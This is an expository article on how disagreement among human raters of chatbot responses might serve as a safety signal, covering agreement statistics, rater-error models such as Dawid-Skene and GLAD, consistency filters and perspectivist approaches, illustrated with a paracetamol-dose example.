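# Disagreement Among Human Raters as a Safety Signal

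## Background: raters, preference labels and the safety question

Companies that build AI models employ people to judge what the models write. These raters (many papers say "annotators") may be crowdworkers, contractors or, for medical questions, clinicians. They choose the better of two answers, judge whether an answer is safe, or rate how much harm it could do on a five-point scale. Developers use these judgements in training, to teach a model which behaviour to favour, and in testing, to decide whether a finished model behaves well enough.

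Raters often disagree about the same item. Developers usually combine their judgements into one label or score, by majority vote or averaging, and treat the disagreement as noise. Some researchers suspect that the disagreement matters for safety, because a split among careful people may mark a question on which a model should hold back, hand over to a person or work under closer supervision. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the main training method that uses ratings, lists whether disagreement is noise or signal among the field's open questions.

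### From ten opinions to one label

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, and mentions that it has been an awful week and the normal dose isn't working. The model drafts two responses. Response A states the limit on the packet and warns of liver damage above it. Response B leaves out the figure, asks whether the user is safe and gives a crisis line number. The prompt and its two responses form a preference pair, and ten raters say which response is better. Five choose A, reasoning that the limit is on every packet and a person in pain deserves a straight answer, while the other five choose B because the message could come from someone planning an overdose. If the user had also said that nobody would miss them, suppose nine raters would choose B and one would choose A.

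A training set normally stores one label per pair. When ten raters split 9–1 in favour of B, the label is "B is better". When they split 5–5, there is no majority, so the developer drops the pair, picks a label at random or asks an eleventh person. If the pair stays in the data, nothing in its label distinguishes it from the 9–1 pair.

Many projects miss the split because they don't ask ten people. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern that later systems adapted. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that, to save money, most of its comparisons were labelled by only one contractor. With one rater per pair, the label on the 5–5 question depends on who happened to be working. The InstructGPT team wrote that repeat labels could help find where contractors disagree and where one model is unlikely to suit them all. Some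 early projects also discarded detail from individual judgements. They let raters say how strongly they preferred a response on an eight-point scale, then, as Lambert notes, reduced the answer to A or B for training.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these labels in two stages. First, the developer trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. For InstructGPT, a team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and training adjusted the reward model until the response a rater preferred tended to get the higher number. (The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula, converts the difference between two such numbers into the probability that a rater prefers one response.) In the second stage, the language model answered prompts from a further set of 31,000, which had no human labels. The reward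 model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. A verdict on the paracetamol question therefore affects answers about much more than paracetamol, because the reward model applies what it learned from that verdict to prompts no rater saw.

AI models now supply a good deal of the feedback that people once gave. How the leading companies mix the two is not public, though Lambert reports that they still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage. Developers who use AI judges still have to aggregate human ratings, because they check the judges against people. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, ran this check on an AI system that grades how chatbots respond to suicidal users. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, and the rating that at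 least two of them gave became the reference. Of the 450 reference ratings, 113 came from a 2–1 vote, and these counted the same as unanimous ones in the comparison with the AI judge.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of rater pairs that give the same verdict. Ten raters form 45 pairs. On the 9–1 question, 36 of those pairs agree (80%), and on the 5–5 question, 20 agree (44%).

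Raw agreement percentages are misleading when tasks differ, because people who guess also agree some of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), hired labellers choosing between two summaries agreed with the researchers 72% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes another early project in which researchers choosing among four options agreed with one another about 60% of the time. Guessing would produce 50% agreement with two options and 25% with four. Agreement was therefore slightly better in the four-option task, where it covered 47% of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement, compared with 44% in the two-option task.

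Cohen's kappa expresses that distance for two raters. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement to expect by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance; negative values are worse than chance. Suppose two raters sort 100 chatbot responses into safe and unsafe:

| | Rater 2: unsafe | Rater 2: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
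| Rater 1: unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Rater 1: safe | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 90 of 100 responses, calling 5 unsafe and 85 safe, so p_o = 0.90. Each calls 10% of responses unsafe. If they did so at random, both would say "unsafe" 1% of the time (0.10 × 0.10) and both would say "safe" 81% of the time (0.90 × 0.90), so p_e = 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. The 90% agreement comes mostly from unsafe responses being rare, which is why the formula subtracts chance agreement. Of the 15 responses that either rater flagged, they agreed on five. *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes the result as the proportion of agreement left once chance agreement is removed.

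Chance agreement can be defined in different ways, which *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* explains with coin flips. Cohen's version, used above, gives each rater an unfair coin weighted to match how often that rater uses each label. If both raters had fair coins instead, p_e would be 0.50 and the agreement coefficient for the same table would be 0.80.

Chance agreement affects how published safety figures should be read. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians judged model responses about suicide, psychosis and emotional reliance as desirable or undesirable, and agreed 71–77% of the time. If they found half the responses undesirable, that corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.42 to 0.54. If they found only 15% undesirable, labeling responses at random at that rate would produce about 75% agreement. The announcement does not include the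 share of responses they found undesirable.

Two further statistics handle larger panels. Krippendorff's alpha accepts any number of raters, tolerates missing ratings and, on an ordered scale, can treat ratings of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which suits numerical scores, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters and error. Some versions measure only whether raters put items in the same order, and others measure whether they give the same scores. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, point out that when the first kind is higher than the second, some rater is systematically stricter or more lenient.

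Typical kappa values are low. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, two collections of preference pairs with several raters per pair. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as "fair" on a widely used scale, though *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, an orthopaedic study that relies on the scale, acknowledges that the scale's boundaries are arbitrary.

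Expert raters may agree or disagree, and their level of agreement reflects the instructions as much as the subject. Bentley's clinicians reached an alpha of 0.77. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot answers to mental-health prompts on eight qualities. Their overall alpha was 0.15 and their ICC was 0.27, so only about a quarter of the variation reflected the answers. Bentley's raters all worked for one company, filled in a 30-item form that defined each item, and received feedback after every batch. Jafari's raters had a 90-minute calibration session and then scored broad qualities such as empathy on five-point scales.

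Some of the psychiatrists' disagreement would also disappear if they compared pairs of responses, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same response. On "boundaries", meaning how clearly the chatbot states its limits, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 while another spread scores over 3, 4 and 5, and alpha fell to −0.203.

### Abstaining, deferring and extra oversight

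When a system detects a contested case, an item on which careful raters disagree, one of three ways it could respond is to abstain, or withhold a verdict or an answer. For example, a chatbot might decline to name a maximum dose. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a milder approach already in use, "safe completions", a training method under which a model may give a partial or high-level answer instead of risky detail.

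The system can defer, which means handing the decision to a person. For example, a pharmacist might join the chat and decide what to tell the user. Giving the user a crisis-line number does not count as deferring, because the system has already chosen its answer and the user may never call.

Alternatively, the system can keep acting under extra oversight, with added checks or reviewers. For example, ChatGPT re-routes sensitive conversations to safer models.

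OpenAI re-routes conversations based on their sensitivity. Jafari and colleagues propose using disagreement among experts instead, with the system behaving more conservatively or calling in a human reviewer where experts diverge most. Nobody can poll raters about a live question, so the system would have to learn from past disagreements to predict how raters would divide on a new one.

### Three claims and an objection

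The proposal rests on three claims, and any of them could hold while the others fail.

Raters can disagree for reasons other than error. Rater error here means a judgement that the rater would withdraw on a careful second look, and human label variation means the disagreement that remains when everyone has judged carefully. The direct way to tell them apart is to ask the raters to look again. There is some reason to expect even splits to remain when they do. If ten raters would otherwise agree but each erred independently one time in ten, a lone dissenter would appear on 39% of items and a 5–5 split on about one in 670. However, errors are not always independent, because a confusing item can mislead every rater. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) traces disagreement in safety ratings to misunderstood tasks, unclear policy and differing values. Clearer instructions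 should fix the first and a better-drafted policy the second, so only disagreement over values should last as a property of the item.

The claim that disagreement marks the cases where mistakes are harmful needs evidence from comparing disagreement with an independent measure of harm, because people also divide evenly over harmless questions, such as whether a poem should rhyme. The psychiatrists' scores modestly support the claim. Their average deviation was 0.598 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for answers that risked punishing behaviour linked to ADHD. The gap is statistically significant, but it is only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale, and a disagreement threshold low enough to flag most of the suicide items would probably flag many of the ADHD ones too.

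Only a trial could show that acting on disagreement reduces harm without placing too great a burden on users and reviewers. It would have to count the answers users lost and the hours reviewers spent as well as the harm avoided. The burden could be large. By the criteria of *Diverging Preferences*, about 39% of MultiPref's pairs show diverging preferences, and no company will send two in five questions to human reviewers. Jafari and colleagues add that too much escalation does the most harm to people with little access to professional care, for whom the chatbot may be the only support available.

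One objection is that most disagreements come from carelessness or taste, and a system must still act. Carelessness is easy to document. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a rater who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which a rater had given identical content clearly different scores, and judged that in 25 of them the rater had no real opinion to express. Discussion also resolves a lot of disagreement. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that its researchers agreed on roughly 65% to 80% of comparisons when they judged alone and about 95% when they discussed them. However, summaries are a less sensitive subject than suicide, and people may simply give way in discussion.

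Some of the evidence on carelessness counts against the sceptics. Aggregating ratings would be harmless if careless mistakes cancelled out, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters also tended to see less harm. Removing these raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers doubt that inattention explains all of the inconsistency, since raters who passed attention checks were inconsistent too.

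The need to act is harder to answer, because the user is waiting for a reply about paracetamol and anything the chatbot does will go against some raters' preference. If it abstains because the raters split 5–5, it withholds the dose, which is most of what Response B did. Half the raters thought Response B was the worse choice.

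## Separating rater error from ambiguous items

A 5–5 split on the paracetamol question could come from inattentive raters, a confusing prompt, or disagreement among careful people. A developer has to find out which before acting on the split. Crowdsourcing researchers, who pay many people to label the same items, have worked on a version of this problem for decades, but mostly to recover one correct label from unreliable workers.

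In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) want developers to reduce noise through better task design and then use the remaining disagreement. They reject the idea that every answer to a subjective question is equally valid, because any set of labels contains some noise and some disagreements are of no interest. However, it is hard to tell noise from opinion without an answer key.

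### Estimating each rater's errors

Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to combine several doctors' records of the same patients without knowing the patients' true answers. Their method estimates each item's true label together with an error table for each rater, which holds the probability of each answer for each possible true label. The calculation starts from a guess at the true labels, fills in the error tables from that guess, uses the tables to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

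Suppose three raters judge four chatbot replies about paracetamol:

| Reply | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Encourages an overdose | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 2. Explains how to store the tablets | safe | safe | safe |
| 3. Tells a distressed user the maximum dose | unsafe | unsafe | safe |
| 4. Withholds the dose and gives a crisis line | safe | safe | unsafe |

The share of raters who said "unsafe" can serve as the starting guess. The four replies then have probabilities of 1, 0, 2/3 and 1/3 of being unsafe. These add up to 2, so the expected split is two unsafe replies and two safe ones.

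The next step is to compute each rater's error table. Rater 1 called replies 1 and 3 unsafe. Those replies account for 1.67 of the 2 expected unsafe replies, so Rater 1 catches an estimated 83% of unsafe replies. They also account for 0.33 of the 2 expected safe replies, so Rater 1's estimated false-alarm rate is 17%. Rater 2 gave the same answers and therefore has the same error table. Rater 3 called replies 1 and 4 unsafe, and by the same arithmetic catches an estimated 67% of unsafe replies, with a false-alarm rate of 33%.

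The method then uses these tables to revise the labels. If reply 3 is unsafe, the chance of seeing "unsafe, unsafe, safe" is 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.33, or 0.231. If it is safe, the chance is 0.17 × 0.17 × 0.67, or 0.019. The two labels were equally likely before considering the ratings, so the probability that reply 3 is unsafe is 0.231 / (0.231 + 0.019), or 93%, up from 67% before the revision. The probability for reply 4 falls from 33% to 7%.

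A second round takes reply 3 to 99.7% and leaves Rater 3 catching 53% of unsafe replies with a false-alarm rate of 47%, which is close to chance. But Rater 3 wasn't guessing. Someone who believes that withholding a dose from a person in pain is the dangerous choice would give exactly these four answers. The method can't record that belief because it counts every departure from the true label as an error. In a larger set with many clear-cut replies, Rater 3's error table would look better, but the method would still count one side as mistaken on replies 3 and 4.

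The method does well when there really is a right answer. It can even side with the minority, as an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), shows. In terms of safety labels, suppose 20% of replies are unsafe, and two raters call a reply unsafe while a third calls it safe. The two who said "unsafe" raise many false alarms, on 40% and 30% of safe replies, and catch 75% and 65% of unsafe ones. The third misses only 10% of unsafe replies and correctly passes 80% of safe ones. The calculation is

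unsafe: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

safe: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

so the reply has an 89% chance of being safe, although the vote went 2–1 the other way. The method also copes with people who click without reading. If a rater calls 90% of replies unsafe whatever they contain, the same 0.9 appears in both lines and has no effect on the result.

The method assumes that each item has one true label and that a rater's chance of error is the same for every item with that label. In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) qualify the first assumption, writing that their software estimates the true class "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined". The second assumption fails whenever some items are harder than others. Carpenter or Passonneau (they write only "one of the co-authors") had seen this in a project to mark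 names in text, where people tended to miss the same difficult names and so agreed with one another while being wrong.

These assumptions also affect how to interpret the method's confidence. Passonneau and Carpenter applied it to the meanings of 45 words in context, with up to 25 crowdworkers per sentence. Most of the resulting labels had high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. That certainty is useful for building a dictionary resource but carries a risk for a safety team, because 99.7% certainty about reply 3 means only that the label fits the error tables best, and careful people might still reject it.

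### Adding the difficulty of the item

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009), relaxed the second assumption. Their model, GLAD, gives each rater a skill α and each item an ease β, and sets the probability of a correct label at

p(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)).

A rater with a skill of 2 is right 98% of the time on an easy item (β = 2) and 55% of the time on a hard one (β = 0.1). As β approaches zero, even the best rater can do little better than guess. A rater with negative skill tends to give the wrong answer, perhaps because they misunderstood the instructions, and the model can reverse that rater's votes.

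In one simulation, half of the images were hard, and weak raters were right on only 54% of those. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, compared with 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's method and 11.2% for majority vote. (Majority vote could only do this badly with about 25 bad raters for every good one, but the paper gives the reverse ratio.) In a test on 160 real photographs, the task was to tell smiles of enjoyment from social smiles. GLAD matched certified experts on 78% of them, and majority vote matched the experts on 72%.

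In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) also let items differ in how well they separate good raters from poor ones and in how easily a rater can guess the answer. They argue that Dawid and Skene's method misses features of real rating data and so biases any model trained on its results.

Once the model includes difficulty, it allows for the possibility that Rater 3 dissented because replies 3 and 4 are hard. This is fairer to Rater 3, and a developer could use the difficulty estimate to choose items to review more closely. But GLAD still assumes that a hard item has a correct answer. A blurred photograph of a smile and a dispute about crisis advice can produce the same 5–5 split and the same value of β.

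Rater skill offers one way to tell hard items from contested ones. The best raters should agree more often than the rest on an item that is merely hard, but stay divided on a contested one. However, GLAD normally infers skill from the same votes, so a rater who sides with the minority on contested items gets a lower skill estimate. Whitehill and colleagues' model also lets a developer set the labels of items whose answers are known. They had another purpose in mind for this feature, but estimating skill from those items alone would prevent contested items from affecting the estimates.

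Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty dropped the assumption that each item has one true label. Their CrowdTruth framework, set out in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), scores raters, items and categories. An item scores well if raters choose similar labels for it, a rater scores well for choosing labels similar to other people's, and a category scores well if other raters usually apply it when one does. A later version computes the three scores together, so that disagreement on an unclear item lowers a rater's score less, and disagreement from an unreliable rater lowers an item's score less.

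Suppose ten raters sort replies into "medical risk", "self-harm risk" and "no risk". A rater who repeatedly disagrees with the group gets a lower score, and a reply gets a lower score if the group splits on it but agrees on the others. If raters keep splitting between "medical risk" and "self-harm risk" across dozens of replies, the two categories probably overlap, and the developer should redefine them.

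Rater 3 would fare better under CrowdTruth than under Dawid and Skene's method, though CrowdTruth still counts agreement with other raters as quality. It also shows where raters disagree but not why. A reply can get a low score because it is badly written, because it lacks context or because raters hold different values.

### Ratings without a stable preference

All these methods assume that a rating expresses a judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues dispute this, and their objection challenges anyone who interprets disagreement between raters as a difference in values. It applies even to perspectivist researchers, who keep each rater's judgement instead of merging them, because some ratings may not reflect any view. The idea comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question at different times often gave answers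 that barely correlated. Many had no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types:

| Type | What the rater is doing | Test | What to do with the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering without an opinion because the task requires an answer | Repeat the item later and see whether the score jumps | Exclude it or give it less weight |
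| Constructed preference | Forming an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out | Reword the item without changing its meaning | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | Misreading the task or the scale, or rushing | Look for scores that make no sense, and swap the order of the options | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | Reporting a view they hold | Check that the view survives repeats and rewording and fits their answers to related items | Train on it |

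The tests of consistency don't detect when raters interpret the same term differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can be perfectly consistent while answering a different question. Detecting this requires interviews or a statistical check on whether an item works differently for different groups.

The evidence on repeated items comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of similar items scored by the same person, and in 136 of them the scores were at least 15 points apart. That count overstates the inconsistency, because only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical responses, and a person may reasonably give different scores to different answers. Of those 65 pairs, 44 had truly identical content.

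Of those 44 cases, 25 were non-attitudes, all concerning factual questions or small talk such as greetings and thanks. Another 18 involved opinions, values or writing tasks. The researchers attributed 13 of these to constructed preferences, four to measurement artefacts and one to a genuine but unsettled view. This pattern partly reflects the method, since the researchers considered the content when they classified each case. Even so, the examples of people rating without an opinion come from material that has little to do with safety. On value-laden material, people seemed to have reasons but to weigh them differently from day to day.

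An unsteady rating of that kind can still be useful. Someone who picks response A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be defensible. They worry that the rating may depend on something a model shouldn't learn from, such as a choice of words.

Ghafouri and colleagues used the *PluriHarms* dataset to test how wording affects raters' scores. For that dataset, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. Nobody saw a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues chose three pairs of prompts that they considered to be the same request in different words. In 16.7% of comparisons, the same person's scores for the two prompts differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5% for a harmless pair about bank executives' education, 22% for a pair about security research and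 24% for a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

The reactor pair is the most worrying because the wording shifted the whole group's scores. The average was 80 for one version and 65 for the other, and hiring more raters wouldn't remove that gap. However, a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a rater might see a real difference between ignoring a reactor's alarms and disabling its automatic shutdown.

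### Whether the filter removes sincere minorities

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the less consistent PluriHarms raters flipped 18.6% of harm verdicts and moved average ratings by about 13 points out of 100. Both figures look too high to be the effect of the filter alone.

The researchers ranked raters by consistency and split them at the median. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether the prompt scored above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half, rather than from all raters, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%). Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The published figure probably comes from adding these two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves' average ratings, so dropping one half would move the overall average by about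 half that, or six to seven points.

Votes also flip unusually easily in PluriHarms. Li and colleagues started from about 62,600 machine-written prompts on an eleven-level scale from benign to clearly harmful, and aimed to take 84% of the final set from the middle five levels. Many of the prompts are therefore near the cut-off, where a small change in the panel can reverse the vote. Using only a random half of the raters would also have flipped some of these votes.

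A bigger problem is how the filter defines consistency. Because they had no repeated prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation they would expect in a random selection of the same rater's scores, and counted a high ratio as inconsistency.

But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater might sensibly give 20 to a parent asking which medicines to lock away and 95 to someone asking how to hurt themselves, and the filter would count the difference as inconsistency. It would treat a rater who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm as consistent. Scoring by topic also tends to produce high harm ratings on borderline prompts, which may explain part of the strong correlation (−0.65) between a rater's inconsistency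 and their average harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the correlation as a sign that unstable raters are too permissive, but it could equally mean that people who read closely find fewer prompts harmful.

The filter doesn't seem to remove any demographic group disproportionately, since age, education, politics, religion and several psychological measures predicted almost none of the differences in consistency between raters. This is only partly reassuring, because background also explains little of how people rate harm. In Li and colleagues' analysis, raters' traits accounted for 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed traits to combine, while features of the prompts accounted for 27%. The filter could therefore remove people who share a minority view without changing the panel's demographics.

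So the filter probably removes some sincere people, especially those who are more permissive or draw finer distinctions. It is also crude, because consistency varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate cluster of bad raters, and most people's scores varied less within a theme than random grouping would produce. A filter based on repeated items would be better, because it would keep a dissenter who gives the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether any such filter leads to a better reward model.

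### Strain on raters, and the rules they follow

A rater can also be steady within a session and change over a longer period. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing material, or other strain at work, could alter which responses people prefer. They adapt the Bradley-Terry model so that each response's score depends on the rater's state s:

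p_s(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A | s) − r(B | s)),

where σ is the function that turns a difference between scores into a probability. The reward model then learns the average of these probabilities over all the states that raters were in.

Suppose a rater has a 40% chance of choosing the warmer of two responses when rested and an 80% chance after weeks of reading about suicide. If half of the ratings come from raters under that strain, the warmer response is chosen 60% of the time. Collecting ten times as many ratings under the same conditions would only measure that 60% more precisely. It would average out random changes in mood, but not a shift that pushes many raters the same way.

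Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and report no measured effect. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less on people who compare chatbot responses. Preference datasets also rarely record what a rater had seen earlier, how long they had worked or when they last took a break. The idea still matters for checks that use repeated items, because a strained rater who sees the repeat an hour later in the same shift may give the same answer and pass the check.

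Some raters are consistent but follow a rule that nobody else can see. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* describes a way to infer such rules from the labels alone. A language model first marks which concepts each text contains, such as a mention of a weapon or a chatbot changing the subject. A simple statistical model then finds combinations of concepts that predict when a particular rater will say "unsafe", and treats everything else as safe. To test the method, the researchers told one AI rater to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the inferred rules reflected this difference.

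The next analysis used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each judged 350 chatbot conversations, and compared each person's inferred rules with rules inferred from safety experts' labels. Raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response, but some marked conversations unsafe because the user said something harmful, even when the chatbot answered safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without challenging a harmful remark, and the instructions didn't settle whether such a response was safe. Counting votes can't distinguish a misread task from an unclear policy, because both add to the "unsafe" total.

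With enough items, the same approach could show that Rater 3's labels aren't random, because they would support the rule "unsafe when the chatbot withholds medical information." It can't show whether Rater 3 would agree with that rule. A person who judges the whole conversation may have misread the task, or may think that a chatbot shouldn't engage with such users at all. The inferred rules are also approximate. On one dataset of AI-generated labels, simple either-or rules matched between 71% and 83% of each AI rater's verdicts.

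### Testing a split

These methods suggest testing a split in sequence by repeating the item, rewording it, clarifying the rule and asking raters for their reasons. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that thorough retests and interviews roughly double the cost of annotation, so a developer would probably reserve the full sequence for items on which raters split the first time. This would miss items on which every rater makes the same mistake.

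The ten raters split 5–5 over whether to state the paracetamol dose (Response A) or withhold it and offer a crisis line (Response B). The developer first asks them to judge the pair again, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably on a different day, after different work. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that routinely repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. If one rater from each side switches, the eight who gave the same answer twice are still split 4–4. It makes sense to discard the other two raters' verdicts on this item but keep the rest of their work, since someone with no settled view about painkillers may have a firm one about weapons.

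Next, the developer rephrases the user's message without changing its meaning and shows the responses in the opposite order. One of the remaining A voters chooses whichever response comes first, so the vote becomes 3–4.

The third step is to clarify the rule. One rater who voted B thought the guidelines banned all dosage figures. After learning that they allow anything printed on the packet, this rater switches to A, and the split becomes 4–3. The developer has to be careful at this step, because a new rule can make raters agree without resolving what they disagreed about. If the guidelines said "never give doses to a user who mentions a bad week", all seven raters could apply them and agree, but whoever wrote the guidelines would have made the choice for them. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* makes the similar point that clarifying an ambiguous policy often means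 choosing between values. A clarification should therefore correct misreadings of the rule without changing the rule itself.

The last step is to ask the seven for their reasons. People are often wrong about why they made a decision and may invent a justification afterwards, so a good explanation doesn't prove that a rating was careful. Reasons are more useful for exposing mistakes. If a rater overlooked the sentence about the normal dose not working and withdraws the judgement after rereading it, the original rating was a rater error. The developer can also compare each rater's reasons with the rules inferred from their other labels. A rater who cites the risk of overdose but marks every mention of medicine as unsafe probably isn't weighing that risk.

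Suppose no rater withdraws their rating. Four say that refusing to answer would fail the many users who are simply in pain, and three say that the rare user planning an overdose matters more. The case is contested because all seven read the same message, understood the same rule and each gave the same rating twice, yet they still split 4–3.

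## Perspectivist NLP: keeping each rater's judgement

After the tests on the paracetamol question, seven careful raters remained, and they still split 4–3. A majority vote would record that Response A is better and lose the other three judgements. Perspectivism, a movement in natural language processing (NLP, the field that builds software to handle text), holds that many language tasks have no single correct label, so a dataset should keep every rater's judgement. CrowdTruth was an earlier version of this idea.

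### Splits that reappear with new raters

In textual inference, a rater assumes one sentence is true and judges whether a second sentence follows from it. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took 500 sentence pairs from five existing datasets and showed each to 50 crowdworkers, who moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". The judgement for one pair depended on whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully.

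If disagreement were only noise around a right answer, the ratings for a pair would form a single hump. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski held back ten ratings per pair, fitted a single bell curve and a mixture of curves to the rest, and checked which better predicted the held-back ratings. On 20% of the 496 usable pairs, the mixture included a second curve with more than a fifth of the total weight. Most of the other pairs had one hump, so the usual assumption of a single answer held for most of the data.

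The held-back ratings show that new raters would probably split in the same way, but not that each person would give the same answer twice. A sentence that misleads half its readers would also produce two peaks in the ratings. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes such a case, in a task with sentences like "she began the book", where the reader has to supply the missing activity. Raters disagreed because they had trouble imagining a different scenario, although usually only one label was correct.

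Giving raters more context didn't reduce disagreement either. When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed raters single words, then sentences, then paragraphs, the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. They call this result exploratory, since longer texts are also more tiring to judge. Still, a developer can't assume that showing raters more of a conversation will resolve their disagreement.

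Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, turned such findings into a programme. They ran no new experiment, relying on earlier studies of language and medicine, including one in which pathologists grading ovarian cancer slides reached a kappa of only 0.25. They distinguish two versions of perspectivism. Under the weak version, developers collect many judgements per item but may still reduce them to one label. Under the strong version, they keep all the judgements through training or testing. (A later survey, *Perspectivist Approaches to Natural Language Processing*, describes the weak version as collecting and analysing separate labels without training or testing on them.)

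Weak perspectivism can remove the items a safety team wants to find. Basile and colleagues list one such method, which uses at least 12 raters per item and discards any item without a statistically significant majority. With 12 raters and an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, it would discard any item with a split closer than 10–2.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for differences between raters that aren't errors. Plank preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that two views can't both hold. The term covers ambiguous items, unsure raters and questions with several right answers, as well as conflicts of belief. How a chatbot should respond depends on the cause. If raters split because the paracetamol message is ambiguous, the chatbot could ask the user what they meant. If raters read the message the same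 way but weigh the risks differently, a clarifying question may not resolve the disagreement.

Plank's paper is also a position paper, based on a review of earlier studies and a catalogue of datasets with several labels per item. Plank acknowledges that separating errors from real variation remains an open problem, and notes that most researchers who train models on disagreement still score them against a single correct label. In *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021) argue that testing should capture disagreement too.

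### Three ways to use the labels

Developers who keep every judgement can use them in several ways, which differ in how much they need to know about the raters.

| Method | Takes in | Puts out | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | A text and the share of raters who chose each answer | A predicted share for each answer | Several ratings per item, with no record of who gave them |
| Per-rater heads | A text and each rater's own label | One predicted label per rater | Rater IDs and many ratings from each person |
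| Jury learning | A text, the raters' identities and backgrounds, and a choice of jury | Each juror's predicted vote and a verdict | Rater IDs, background details and enough raters in each group |

A soft label replaces "B is better" with the proportions behind it. Training then penalises the model by the cross-entropy

L = −(q_A ln p_A + q_B ln p_B),

where q is the share of raters who chose each response and p is the model's prediction. Suppose the model gives B a 90% chance of winning on the 5–5 question. If the dataset stores the hard label "B", the penalty is 0.11, and a more cautious prediction of 50% would cost 0.69. Training therefore pushes the model towards confidence. With the soft label, the 90% prediction costs 1.20, and 50% has the lowest possible penalty.

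Ordinary training doesn't teach a model how human judgements are divided. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski trained BERT, a language model from Google, on standard single labels and compared its probabilities with the spread of human ratings. The mismatch, measured by cross-entropy, was 0.37, while random variation would account for 0.03. The model's confidence tended to reflect the dataset as a whole, so it could be high for a sentence pair on which people disagreed.

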